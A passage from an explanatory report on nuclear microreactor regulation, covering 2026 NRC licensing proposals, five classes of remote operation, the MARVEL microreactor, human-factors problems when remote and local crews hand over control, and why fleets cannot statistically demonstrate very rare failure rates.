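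A separate NRC proposal from July 1, 2026, has much less to do with operators, though the agency called it its most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes 17 main provisions, none of which deals with operator staffing or human factors. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would amend eight parts of the regulations, including Part 53 but not Part 55, which covers operators' licenses. The NRC planned to revise Part 55 separately (*The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). Its chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version of the July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

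One provision could still affect the argument indirectly. The NRC wants to define design-basis events in its older licensing rules so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". A promise of 72 hours without operator action after any design-basis event covers only the events that meet the definition. If fewer events meet it, the promise becomes easier to keep, and operators become responsible for more accidents that the automation was not designed to handle.

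Sweden's regulator is more cautious about whether automation and passive safety reduce the number of operators needed. In its foreword to the report by Blackett and colleagues, it notes that vendors often make this claim, but that no reliable operating data yet support it. The foreword is a comment on research, not a Swedish staffing rule. It also doesn't contradict Part 53, which requires designers to demonstrate by analysis that such claims hold.

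### Five classes of remote operation

Unattended and remote operation are different ideas. A plant that runs itself reduces the need for operators, while remote operation moves them somewhere else. Oncken and colleagues propose five classes of remote operation, each of which includes the powers of the ones before it:

| Class | What people at the remote center can do | Is it practical under US security rules? |
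|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the plant | Yes, already in use |
| 2 | Also send commands from a preset list | Possibly |
| 3 | Also control equipment that is not important to safety | Possibly |
| 4 | Also control equipment that is important to safety | Probably not |
| 5 | Also control the safety-related systems that protect the reactor | Probably not |

The classes measure access to equipment, not how much of the work is automatic. A Class 2 reactor might run itself for months or need a remote operator to send commands all day.

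Computer security is the main obstacle to Classes 4 and 5. Oncken and colleagues explain that the NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency recommend letting digital data flow only outward from the most sensitive systems. This prevents attackers from sending those systems commands from outside, but it also prevents a remote operator from doing so during a takeover.

This fits a self-reliant plant reasonably well. Part 53 requires operators to be able to shut down the reactor from where they are, and a designer could try to meet that requirement in Class 2 by putting shutdown on the preset list. But the list contains only actions that somebody foresaw, so if the reactor gets into an unforeseen state, the remote operator may know exactly what to do and have no command for it. Someone would then have to travel to the site, which could mean reaching a remote mine in bad weather within the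 72 hours.

MARVEL, a microreactor under construction at Idaho National Laboratory, shows that designers need to decide on remote operation early. It will produce up to 100 kilowatts of heat and about 20 kilowatts of electricity. GE Vernova Hitachi has proposed using it to demonstrate remote operation, but *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken and Eggers, 2026) found that only Class 2 may be possible. The reactor's control network is isolated from outside networks, and the laboratory is unlikely to allow a digital connection to it. An analog link carrying a few fixed commands might be acceptable if the operators stayed within the laboratory's own network, for example in Idaho Falls. Oncken and Eggers think Class 3 might also have been possible if the designers had planned for it from the start.

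### Taking over from a distance

In *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues compare two ways of arranging remote control of a reactor. In one, the site keeps a full control room with staff who can take charge. In the other, the site has only a few controls, perhaps a shutdown panel, and the company sends people when it needs them.

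Keeping the local control room creates a second handover. If the remote operator sees a fault and passes control to the site, the local crew has to learn the plant's condition from a colleague by phone or radio. The local crew will have been supervising even less closely than the remote one. If the two control rooms use different colors or names for the same equipment, the local crew may misunderstand what they hear. Both sides also have to be certain who is in control.

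A reactor without a local control room has no handover between crews, but its remote operator has nobody to send to look at a valve or listen to a pump. Cameras and extra sensors can detect some of what a person on site would notice. Hughes Green and colleagues add that an operator in charge of several reactors may confuse one with another. They also say that research on remote air traffic control and shipping has found serious difficulties when one person handles several locations.

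A crew that runs a fleet does get more practice. If each reactor needs attention for nine hours a year, a crew responsible for ten reactors gets about 90 hours of real interventions. Most of these will involve ordinary problems, but the crew will at least use the controls and see how the reactors respond.

### Does the problem disappear or move?

Giving fallback responsibility to the machine, which Alberti and colleagues call the tipping point, solves the most urgent part of the out-of-the-loop problem. If a reactor can shut down and cool itself for three days, it hardly matters whether the operator needs two minutes or twenty to understand an alarm. It is more serious if a remote operator misses the alarm entirely, but the next shift still has a chance to notice it.

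The remote staff take on the slower part of the problem. They have to discover that a safety feature is not working as intended, decide whether to send someone, and tell that person what to do. An engineer who is called in knows they have missed everything so far and will ask for a full account, but an operator who has half-watched the same screens for months may wrongly believe they already understand the plant. For a slow fault, the operator's poor awareness could therefore be a bigger problem than the engineer's.

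Judging a plant by system performance is right in principle, because awareness is useful only if it leads to better outcomes. But nobody can measure performance in very rare accidents by waiting for them. If a fleet runs for *N* reactor-years without a given failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that the failure happens less than three times in *N* reactor-years. To show with that confidence that a reactor needs human rescue less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a company would need 30,000 reactor-years without one. A fleet of 100 microreactors would take 300 years to accumulate them.

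Until then, the claim that nobody needs to take over depends on analysis, and therefore on the people who design and maintain the plant. Unlike an out-of-the-loop operator, they don't have to catch up with a changing reactor in minutes. Designers can check one another's work, run tests and correct a drawing before anyone builds from it, so it is reasonable to move difficult decisions from operators to designers.

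A design error can affect more reactors than an operator's error, though. An operator who misreads a gauge usually endangers one reactor. If a factory builds 50 copies of a microreactor with a cooling passage that ice can block, one severe winter could disable several reactors in the same week. The remote crew would then have to recognize a fault that the designers had missed, at more sites than it could send people to.
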